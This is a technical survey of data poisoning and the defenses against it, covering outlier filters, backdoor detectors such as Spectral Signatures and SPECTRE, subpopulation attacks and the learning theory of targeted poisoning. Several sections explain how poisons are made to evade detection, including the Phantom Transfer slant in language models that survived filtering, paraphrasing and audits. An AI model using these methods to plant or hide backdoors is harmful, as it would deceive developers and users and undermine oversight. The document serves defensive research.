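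Another approach searches directly, without scores, for the subset of a given size that the SVM can separate with the widest margin. This is the SVM's counterpart to TRIM. Ding and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even in its simplest form, where the SVM separates a single class from the origin. Unless P = NP, no approximation method runs in time polynomial in both the size of the data and the precision required. These are worst-case results, so heuristics may still do well on ordinary data. But even an exact search would share TRIM's weakness to poisons that fit the model well.

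Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would be enough. Even a perfect model of clean data cannot rule out poisons that each look typical but all deviate in the same direction. They see more promise in the choice of loss function. Suppose the defender could find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The best classifier for the clean data makes at most one extra mistake per poison, so the defender's classifier can make at most that many more mistakes than it on the clean examples. On Enron, 124 poisons could then add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training data, whereas the min-max attack on the SVM added about 21 to the test error. The hinge loss gives no such protection, because a point far on the wrong side of the boundary can have an arbitrarily large loss. But a bounded loss is not convex, so training can get stuck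 at a poor solution, perhaps one prepared by the attacker. Minimizing the number of mistakes exactly is computationally hard in the worst case.

### Beyond linear classifiers

The 2017 certificate, the proof that two points are enough and the fast KKT attack all depend on a convex loss, so none of them applies directly to deep networks. Training a network can reach many different solutions, and Koh and colleagues point out that poisons that work with one random seed may fail with another. They left open whether attacks as powerful as theirs exist for such models. The error rates on Enron and IMDB therefore don't predict what 3% poison would do to a deep network.

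The filters' weakness seems to carry over to neural networks. The stealthy regression poisons also got past defenses on small ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that attackers have good reason to accept weaker poisons in return for stealth, because a defender who notices an attack may discard the whole training set. Filtering can also fail for language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

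## Can outlier removal inside a network find backdoors?

The filters in the previous section mostly examine the data directly, through word counts, pixels or distances from a class average. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, before making a decision. Backdoored examples can have unusual features even when they look normal in the raw data, so several defenses remove examples whose features are outliers. These defenses stop many older backdoors, but attackers who plan for them can evade them.

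### Why training can expose a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to some pictures of trucks and labels them "deer", as in BadNets. The pictures labeled deer then fall into two groups, real deer and marked trucks. The mark may be a single pixel, which hardly changes a picture but is enough on its own to predict the label. Training therefore favors features that respond strongly to it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued that this strong response separates the two groups, and that the spectral filters of robust statistics can find the smaller one.

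When they applied their method to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. They also tried robust training methods that filter gradients, the family SEVER belongs to, and could not reliably find the poison. This is probably again because examples that the network already fits have small gradients.

### Spectral Signatures step by step

The method, called Spectral Signatures, works on one label at a time:

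1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Record the features of every example with a given label, taken from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract their average and find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisons.
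6. After doing this for every label, retrain the network from scratch on the remaining data.

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with that label, Δ the gap between the average clean and average poisoned features, and σ² a limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The gap is large enough if

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

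The direction of greatest variance then points largely toward the poison, as in the spectral filter described earlier. The gap must be about 11σ at a poison share of 5% and about 24σ at 1%, so smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. The attackers added 250 or 500 marked pictures to one class. These were at most 1% of the training set but equal to 5% or 10% of the class's original size, so the method benefits from looking at each class separately. Marked cars among the cats raised the variation in the cats' main direction to 3.4 times its clean value, and marked planes among the birds raised the birds' to 1.8 times.

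In the 16 main tests, the undefended network assigned 74% to 99.9% of marked test pictures to the attacker's class. After removal and retraining, this fell to between 0 and 8.3%, always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The filter removed every poisoned picture in nine of the tests. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the retrained network assigned only 2% of marked pictures to the attacker's class. A defense can therefore succeed without finding all the poison, as long as too little remains for the network to learn the backdoor.

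The method also worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single class, "pets", to make the clean features more varied. However, the filter was given the expected number of poisons, and the poisons were not designed to avoid it.

### Sorting each class into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar idea. A network gives real deer and marked trucks the same label for different reasons, and the difference should be visible in its last hidden layer. For each class, they reduce the features of each example to ten numbers and split the examples into two clusters with the standard 2-means algorithm.

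The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to leave out a suspicious cluster, train a new network on the rest, and let it classify the examples left out. The new network mostly gives clean examples their original labels, but it classifies marked trucks as trucks. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less compute, and it can help because poison tends to form one small cluster, while a clean class often splits roughly in half.

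On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poison from clean data with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on the raw pictures. The method also found all the poison in sets of traffic signs and movie reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. These poisons made up at least a tenth of their class. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to get around the method without controlling the training, but they called for further work.

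### What a robust covariance adds

Like SEVER, Spectral Signatures can miss poison when clean features vary far more in some directions than in others and the poison lies in a direction where they vary little. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this happened in most of the attacks they tried. An attack using 125 pictures marked by a single pixel succeeded 63% of the time without a defense and 83% of the time after Spectral Signatures, which removed clean pictures and left the poison.

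Their remedy is to whiten the features, rescaling them so that the clean data have the same variance in every direction. Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. An ordinary covariance estimate from the mixture includes the poison, so whitening with it hides the poison.

For example, suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in some direction, and 5% of the examples are poisons 20 units away. The ordinary variance in that direction is then about 20, so the standard deviation is about 4.5. After ordinary whitening, the poisons are only 4.3 standard deviations from the center, and moving them further out cannot bring them past 4.4. The whitened data also have a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*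 (2022) shows formally that after ordinary whitening, the top direction matches the poison only by chance. Whitening with a robust covariance estimate, which the poisons barely affect, leaves them about 20 standard deviations out.

SPECTRE first reduces the features to k dimensions. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance with the robust high-dimensional methods described earlier, and uses them to whiten the data. Next, it gives each example a score that falls between its distance along the top direction and its overall distance from the center. The first works best when the poison is concentrated in one direction, and the second works better when the poison is spread over several. Finally, it removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisons, as Spectral Signatures does.

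Hayase and colleagues tested how much each step contributes by leaving some out. The table shows how many poisons each version removed in some of their tests.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisons | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, one version | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel, three versions | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Faint stripes, two versions | 250 | 10 | 115 | 248 |
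| Faint stripes, two versions | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Ordinary whitening was enough against the clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture was correctly labeled as a deer. The robust estimate helped most when there was little poison or when the attacker split it among several triggers. In 15 tests with pixel and stripe triggers, SPECTRE brought the attack success rate below 0.5% every time, while Spectral Signatures did so once.

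These results go beyond what the theory guarantees. The theorem behind the robust estimate assumes normally distributed data and about d²/ε² examples, ignoring constants, where d is the number of features and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, that is 6.7 billion examples, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Even 20 dimensions would need 160,000. The results also depend heavily on k, the number of dimensions kept. With k fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in its worst test. Hayase and colleagues automatically choose the k that makes the data look most anomalous after cleaning, which raised the worst case to 87%.

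Later tests of SPECTRE gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on poisoned synthetic training sets, which are small sets that stand in for large ones. SPECTRE detected the poison in some of them, including one made from pictures of house numbers, but could not separate it from the clean data on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors whose features do not separate

All these methods assume that poisoned and clean examples of a class have visibly different features. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this difference latent separability. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, they ask whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can avoid it.

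They reasoned that poisoned features separate from clean ones because the network learns the trigger as a shortcut that overrides everything else in the picture. They therefore kept the correct labels on some of the pictures with the trigger, so that the network had to combine the trigger with the picture's content. They also used weaker and more varied triggers in the training pictures than in the final attack, which kept the attack effective and scattered the poisoned features.

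The experiments used 150 mislabeled pictures, 0.3% of the training set, and tested two versions of the attack. One blends a faint image into the picture, and the other adds small patches. The experiments also tested a fourth defense, SCAn, which checks whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups. In the last three columns, the first figure is for the blended trigger and the second is for the patches.

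| Defense | Poison removed, six older attacks | Poison removed, new attacks | Clean examples lost | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 76.5% / 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% / 10.0% | 4.5% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 1.2% / 0% | 78.2% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% / 0% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 69.0% / 94.8% |

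SPECTRE was the best of the four defenses against the older attacks. After it cleaned the data, none of those attacks succeeded more than 8% of the time. But it removed almost no poison from the new attacks. Activation clustering removed no poison from two of the older attacks, perhaps because the 150 poisoned examples were only 3% of a class, a much smaller share than in its original tests.

The new attacks also have limits. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabeled pictures to 1,000, the features began to separate again and the poison became much easier to detect. Keeping more of the marked pictures correctly labeled hid the poison better but weakened the attack. For the blended trigger, the success rate without any defense fell from 89% with no such pictures to 57% with 450. Qi and colleagues, who knew which pictures were poisoned, also drew the best straight boundary between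 the poisoned and clean features and found that some difference remained. A better detector might therefore find these poisons, although a real defender could not draw that boundary.

An attacker who controls the training as well as the data can hide the poison more thoroughly. For example, *WaNet* (2021) describes a backdoor that slightly warps the image, and its poisoned examples showed no spectral signature. In most data poisoning, the attacker does not control the training.

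### Can a trigger be told from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that every defense against backdoors has to make some assumption of this kind, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to label any picture "cat" when a hat was added. Some triggers work even when nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes a classifier more likely to answer "deer".

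The core of the argument is hard to dispute. Suppose an attacker pastes hats onto cats in one dataset, while in another, people photographed their cats in hats. If the two datasets are identical, no method that uses only the data can flag one and pass the other. Robust mean estimation has the same limit, since it can't tell rare but genuine extreme values from identical ones planted by an attacker.

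The argument has less force in practice, for two reasons. First, many triggers don't resemble natural features. A truck labeled "deer" is an obvious mistake to anyone who checks the picture, and records of where the data came from could distinguish the two sets of cat pictures. Second, a defender may not care who put the feature there. A network that classifies anything with a hat as a cat is equally easy to manipulate either way, so finding the feature is still useful. However, removing the pictures that contain it would also remove honest pictures of cats in hats.

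*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) reaches a stronger conclusion about a different attacker, one who trains the model. This attacker can make the backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. The backdoor works only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone can add a tennis ball to a picture.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure the strength of a feature by how much one more training example containing it changes the network's output on other examples that contain it. If g(k) is the average output when the training set has k such examples, the strength is

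$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear model to estimate how each training example affects the network's output on every other example. They then searched for the group of examples that most strongly support one another and removed the 10% with the highest scores.

They tested the new defense against standard attacks in eight settings. Without a defense, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures that carried the trigger. With the new defense, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral Signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE each failed in some settings. In one, with 1.5% mislabeled poison, SPECTRE left accuracy on pictures with the trigger at 20%, the same as with no defense. It had removed nearly all the poison from similar attacks in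 Qi and colleagues' tests, and the reason for the difference is unclear. An older defense, which assumes that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples, did slightly better than the new one in six of the eight settings but worse in the other two, both clean-label attacks.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one setting, with 5% poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues had justified it by noting that if adding p poisoned examples one at a time raises the output from low to high, at least one addition must raise it steeply. But the method trains on random halves of the data, so it measures the trigger's strength only at about half the poison. By then the network had already learned the trigger, and further poisoned examples changed nothing. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem. They could see the failure because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a defender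 would not know. They also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

### Phantom Transfer

Language models raise a further difficulty because poisoned text may contain no trigger and no unusual example. In Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that another model had written with a hidden slant toward a chosen subject. The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and filters had removed any open reference to them. The researchers then asked each model 50 variants of "Name your favourite…". Models trained on the slanted answers named the subject noticeably more often than models trained on clean data, which almost never did.

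The table gives these rates for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, after each of the 11 defenses, including a control that removes a random 10% of the data. The "informed" versions used extra information about the attack, and the informed word-frequency defense compared the data with a clean copy of the same dataset.

| Defense | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
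| Unusual word frequencies | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| Language model as judge | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Language model as judge, informed | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Spectral Signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
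| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Each rate is based on 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Paraphrasing had the most consistent effect, cutting the rate by half or more for three of the four subjects. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the drop for Reagan, from 78% to 24%. But paraphrasing never brought the rate close to zero. The last defense, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, removed the slant completely for Stalin and left it in place for the other three.

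The informed judge was told the subject and how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, while the ordinary judge flagged 8% of clean ones. Similar judges caught every poisoned example in five other attacks, so prompts of this kind can detect some attacks.

These results are much weaker evidence about robust statistics than they appear to be in the table. By default, every example in the datasets was poisoned, as if a company had fine-tuned a model on a dataset that came entirely from an attacker. Robust estimation assumes a clean majority, and here even a perfect filter would have left nothing to train on.

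Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering also ran on features from a separate sentence-embedding model that had never trained on the poison. These methods rely on training to amplify the trigger, so this did not test them as designed. Their failure still shows that an off-the-shelf embedding doesn't reveal the slant.

When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success varied with the percentage of poisoned examples. On Google's open model Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Other attacks on language models depend more on the number of poisoned examples. If the percentage is what matters, mixing data from many independent sources would weaken this attack.

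Another version used a trigger, so that a mention of Reagan made the model favor Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned, which is the limit of what any robust estimator can tolerate. Neither filtering with the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it.

Auditing the finished model worked better than filtering the data, but only for the simpler attack, which had no trigger. When the researchers asked the Gemma-3 model with a pro-Reagan slant directly about its preferences, a judge model flagged something unusual in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the clean model. Having the model complete a revealing sentence gave mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several steps, barely distinguished the slanted model from the clean one. Direct questions and unfinished sentences did much worse against the version with a trigger,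 since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger mostly sees normal behavior. Draganov and colleagues suggest also looking inside the model, for example by comparing its internal activations before and after fine-tuning.

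## Does a bound on overall error protect small groups and single inputs?

Most robust estimators and filters come with one of two guarantees. Some guarantees limit how far the estimated parameters can move, like the spectral filter's bound on the error of a mean. Others limit the average loss on clean data, like the certificate that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated for SVMs. An attacker may not care about either quantity. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved. The applicant gains nothing if the bank's model gets worse overall, and a visible drop in accuracy would attract attention.

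### A small share of the data can be half of a group

A training set has 100,000 examples in 1,000 groups of 100, and a model learns each group's label from that group's examples alone. If an attacker adds 100 mislabeled copies of examples from one group, they make up 0.1% of the training set but half of that group's data. Half is the highest breakdown point an estimator can have. One more copy puts the wrong label in the majority, and the model then misclassifies the whole group. Average error on new data rises by only 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of inputs belong to the group.

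If the clean data has k equal groups and an attacker adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data, the attacker can put them all in one group and raise the contaminated share there to εk/(1+εk). A bound on average error does not rule out high error in that group. The certificate for MNIST-1-7 allowed an error of up to 7%. In a dataset with 1,000 equal groups, a model with 7% error could get every input in 70 of them wrong.

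Inputs that contain a trigger are the extreme case, a group with no clean members. Even one poisoned example makes up all of that group's training data, though a network may need more than one to learn the trigger. The average error on clean inputs need not rise at all, because they never contain the trigger.

A bound on the parameters covers every input, but only loosely. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 features and poisoning has shifted its weights by a vector of length 0.1. If the features are standard normal, the score of a typical input changes by about 0.1. But typical inputs have a length of about 100, and the score of an input of that length pointing in the same direction as the shift changes by 0.1 × 100 = 10. An attacker can get the larger change by choosing the input, or by choosing the shift to suit a known input. Targeted attacks also don't fit easily into classical estimation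 theory. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) remark in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* that it is unclear how to define a targeted attack when the task is to estimate parameters.

### Subpopulation attacks

Real data rarely come sorted into groups, so an attacker first has to find groups that the model treats separately. Jagielski and colleagues designed their subpopulation attacks for an attacker who can only add examples and sees neither the training data nor the finished model. The attacker has similar data, however, and knows the type of model.

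The attacker can choose a group in two ways. FeatureMatch selects everyone who shares certain recorded attributes, such as race, gender and education. ClusterMatch doesn't need such records. The attacker trains a network on their own data, which is similar to the training data, reduces the features from one of its layers to ten dimensions, and sorts the examples into 100 clusters. Features from the last layer worked best. To attack a group, the attacker takes more members of that group from their own data, gives them a wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

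The table shows ClusterMatch's results with as many poisons as clean examples in the group. The two right-hand columns give the rise in error in percentage points. The datasets are CIFAR-10, face photographs that the model sorts by gender, movie reviews, and census records from which the model predicts income.

| Data and model | Poisons, on average | Five worst-hit groups | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
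| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces, only the last layer trained | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces, all layers trained | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, last layers trained | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, all layers trained | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Census records, small network | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

On the first three datasets, the poisons made up between 0.5% and 1.4% of the training data. The attacks did more damage to larger models, possibly because those models learn more specific rules for each group. The figures are for the groups that turned out worst, so a typical group was harmed less. The attacks also raised error for everyone else by one to three points, which is more than the group arithmetic predicts, and a defender with a clean model for comparison might notice the increase.

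FeatureMatch was usually weaker than ClusterMatch, but it lets the attacker choose which group to target. With two poisoned examples for every clean one, the income model's accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. When the attacker did not know the model and built clusters with a different network, the damage to the worst groups on the large CIFAR-10 model fell from about 62 points to 16.

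On a small model, an influence attack like the one on the SVMs did an average of 38.6 points of damage across ten groups of face photographs, compared with 8.4 for mislabeling examples. The attack took hours to run and was too slow for the large model.

### How the defenses did

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples and tested them on four heavily damaged groups of face photographs. The table shows the rise in each group's error, in percentage points, with two poisoned examples for every clean one.

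| Group | No defense | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

On average, TRIM cut the damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18, but neither helped reliably. With fewer poisons, they sometimes made no difference, and on the movie reviews TRIM did little or nothing. TRIM can also make the damage worse, as it did in regression. In an artificial example with 20 honest points in a group and 30 poisons, it discarded the honest points.

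The backdoor defenses did worse. On the face data, activation clustering found every poison but also threw out a quarter of the training set, and the damage to the group fell only from 22 to 19 points. On the review data, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the data and caught 13% of the poisons, about as many as random deletion would catch.

### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that one kind of learner cannot resist these attacks. Their theorem covers data that fall into k non-overlapping groups, and a learner that knows each input's group and gives each group a single label. The learner must also be "locally dependent", meaning that each group's label depends only on the labels of the training examples in that group. For any dataset of n examples, an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to leave such a learner with no better than an even chance of returning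 the same classifier as it would without them.

The proof uses the smallest group, which has at most n/k examples. The attacker adds a copy of each with the label reversed, so half the group's examples have each label. Nothing in the group shows which half is original, since the same attack on a group with the opposite labels would produce the same data. Attacks need fewer poisons when the groups are unequal. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the general bound is 200 poisons, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisons are enough with probability above 99%.

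Earlier research had shown that several kinds of model decide locally in this sense, including nearest-neighbor classifiers and linear models with more parameters than examples. It also suggested that neural networks do too.

Jagielski and colleagues name two ways around the theorem. First, a learner may not decide group by group. Their experiments suggest that networks only partly decide this way, because no group's accuracy fell to zero even when poisons outnumbered clean examples two to one. TRIM's success in the first two groups of the table also suggests this, because the attacker would have won a majority vote within those groups. Second, the theorem applies only to automatic defenses. People could check the model against a carefully labeled validation set, but they would need to know which groups to include.

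With the first way around, a learner that overrules a group's labels because the rest of the data point the other way will also overrule honest groups that really are unusual. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this conflict between resisting poison and learning unusual groups in practice. It studied methods that help a model learn minority groups by giving more weight to examples the model finds hard. On a set of bird pictures, one such method singled out about 95% of the rarest group, water birds photographed on land, but also at least 98% of the poisons. The extra weight raised the success rate of one attack from 0% to over 97%.

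Defenses that delete outliers have the opposite problem. They remove minority examples along with the poisons, which can harm a small group in the same way an attack does. In one test, accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method didn't resolve the conflict. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on an example's loss can distinguish poisons from honest minority examples.

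### Why some groups are easier to attack

Groups differ widely in how much poison it takes to make a model misclassify them. In an early version of the subpopulation experiments, the damage to ten groups in the census data differed by as much as 44 percentage points. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why, using linear SVMs and stronger attacks than label flipping. They measured a group's resistance by the number of poisoned points, relative to the clean data, needed to make the model misclassify at least half of the group.

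On artificial data whose two classes overlapped heavily, nearly all groups were easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, a group's resistance depended more on its own properties, such as its position. The best predictor of resistance was the difference in clean loss between the ordinary model and a model that misclassifies the group. Groups with a smaller difference were easier to attack. This measure also predicted resistance well on the census data. Descriptions that people would find meaningful explained variation in resistance only among selected groups.

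The loss difference matters for the same reason as in Suya and colleagues' one-feature model, where training switches classifiers only once the poisons make up for the extra clean loss. If that extra loss averages D over n clean examples, and one poison's loss can differ by at most L between the two models, the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{nD}{L}$$

poisons. With 10,000 clean examples, D = 0.005 and L = 2, that is 25 poisons. A small group near the boundary between the classes adds little to the average loss even when the model gets it wrong, so D is small. The groups that matter least to the average are therefore often the cheapest to attack.

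### Why average loss barely moves

Average loss is also a poor warning sign for a more general reason. Under Huber contamination, training minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)L_P(\theta)+\varepsilon L_Q(\theta),$$

where $L_P$ and $L_Q$ are the average losses on clean and poisoned data. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that minimize the clean loss, H the matrix of second derivatives of $L_P$ at $\theta_0$, and g the gradient of $L_Q$ there. The influence formula for M-estimators, averaged over the poisons and with H in the denominator, then gives

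$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0=-\varepsilon H^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The clean loss has zero slope at $\theta_0$, so a small move along it costs almost nothing. If G is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on clean test data, that loss rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}GH^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove this for any sufficiently smooth loss with a well-defined minimum that is the same for training and test data.

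The loss on a single group can change much faster than the average loss, because $\theta_0$ minimizes the average and not each group's loss. Suppose half of the clean responses are 1 and half are −1, and a model fits a single constant θ with loss (y−θ)²/2. The clean fit is 0, with a loss of 0.5 on both halves. If 0.1% of the data are poisons with a response of 10, the fit moves to 0.01. The average clean loss rises to 0.50005 (0.01%), but the loss on the −1 half rises to 0.51005 (2%). With a tenth as much poison, the rise in the average would be about 100 times smaller, but the rise on the −1 half would be only about 10 times smaller.

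The expansion is accurate only while the parameters shift little, and in a model with many groups that may require the poison fraction to be extremely small. If each of 1,000 equal groups has its own parameter, the corresponding entry of H is about a thousandth of what it would be if all the data shared one parameter. Poison aimed at one group then moves its parameter by about 1,000εg. This shift is already large at ε = 0.1%, as expected when there is about as much poison as clean data in the group.

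### What happens in language models

Halder and colleagues measured how poison affects overall quality in language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text. They inserted chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a rare character repeated ten times and the reply was either gibberish or a French translation of an English document. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matched model trained without poison. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

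The relative rise in perplexity was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$. The expansion predicts $a = 2$, but $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed during training. It started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

A smooth loss with a well-defined minimum allows only whole-number powers of ε, so some assumption of the expansion must fail. They start from the fact that training stops before it reaches the minimum. A training run learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and hardly moves in directions where it is nearly flat. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence of a great many nearly flat directions.

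Longer training leaves less of the clean signal unlearned, but it also lets the poison push the model further along these flat directions. If the first effect shrinks with training time T as $T^{-\beta}$ and the second grows as $T^{\gamma}$, with β larger than γ, the two balance at a point where the damage is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

With β = 1 and γ = 1/2, for example, the exponent is 4/3. On this account, the smaller models behave differently because their training loss has a noticeably different minimum from the loss on the test text, which adds a term proportional to ε. Halder and colleagues proved the mechanism in a simplified model. Applying it to language models requires further assumptions, including that training happens to last about as long as it takes to reach the balance point.

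If the exponent is below 2, average quality is a somewhat better indicator of poisoning than the smooth theory suggests. Reducing the poison tenfold reduces the damage about 22-fold at an exponent of 4/3, and 100-fold at an exponent of 2. But even when the damage is proportional to ε, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the data would raise perplexity by only about 0.01% unless the constant of proportionality were large. A developer also has no matched clean model for comparison. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do, because they wanted to see a decline in overall quality. They didn't report how often the trigger worked, so their results don't show how much a successful backdoor lowers quality.

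### When the attacker knows the input

Learning theorists have worked out how much protection is possible for a single input. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the training set and one test input with its correct label, then changes up to b of the m training examples to make the model wrong on that input. The error rate here is the chance that the attacker succeeds on a randomly chosen input.

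Gao and colleagues proved that such attacks become harmless as m grows if b grows more slowly than m, for example like √m. If a learner can reach arbitrarily low error given enough clean data from a problem that some classifier in its class solves perfectly, then a modified version of the learner can do the same under attack.

The simplest version trains on a random subset of √(m/b) examples, where m is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. The chance that the subset contains any poison is at most √(b/m). With a million examples and 100 poisons, the learner uses 100 examples, and the chance is at most 1%. If b stays fixed as m grows, the subset grows and the risk shrinks. But if the attacker controls 1% of the data, the subset has 10 examples however large the dataset is.

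This version works only if the attacker can't predict the subset. A second version also resists attackers who know the learner's random choices. It splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned example can affect only a few votes.

Gao and colleagues showed that if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, the guarantee can fail completely, with error approaching 100% on some linear classification problems. In high dimensions, a smaller share can be enough. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a learner that has to return a linear classifier can't withstand a poisoned share proportional to 1/√d, which is about 1% for 10,000 features, ignoring constants. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on real data, more accurate methods such as convolutional networks were often easier to attack, and neither dropout nor a penalty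 on large weights helped.

Hanneke and colleagues found that when some classifier in the class makes no mistakes on clean data and a fixed share η of the examples is replaced, the best possible error is proportional to dη. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. If the groups can have any combination of labels, d is the number of groups.

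The factor d comes from the attacker's knowledge of the input. Suppose 100 rare groups each supply 0.1% of the data, and one common group supplies the other 90%. An attacker who can replace 0.1% of the examples can reverse all the labels in one rare group. An attacker who doesn't know the input must pick a group in advance, which raises the average error by 0.1 percentage points. An attacker who knows the input can pick the rare group that contains it, so every input in the 100 rare groups, 10% of all inputs, is vulnerable.

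The problem is harder when even the best classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the labels in one group are as unpredictable as the tosses of a nearly fair coin. A deterministic learner predicts heads once the share of heads in the training data passes some threshold. If the coin's true bias is at that threshold, an attacker who knows the next toss can push the share to the wrong side of it. The learner is then wrong nearly every time instead of about half the time.

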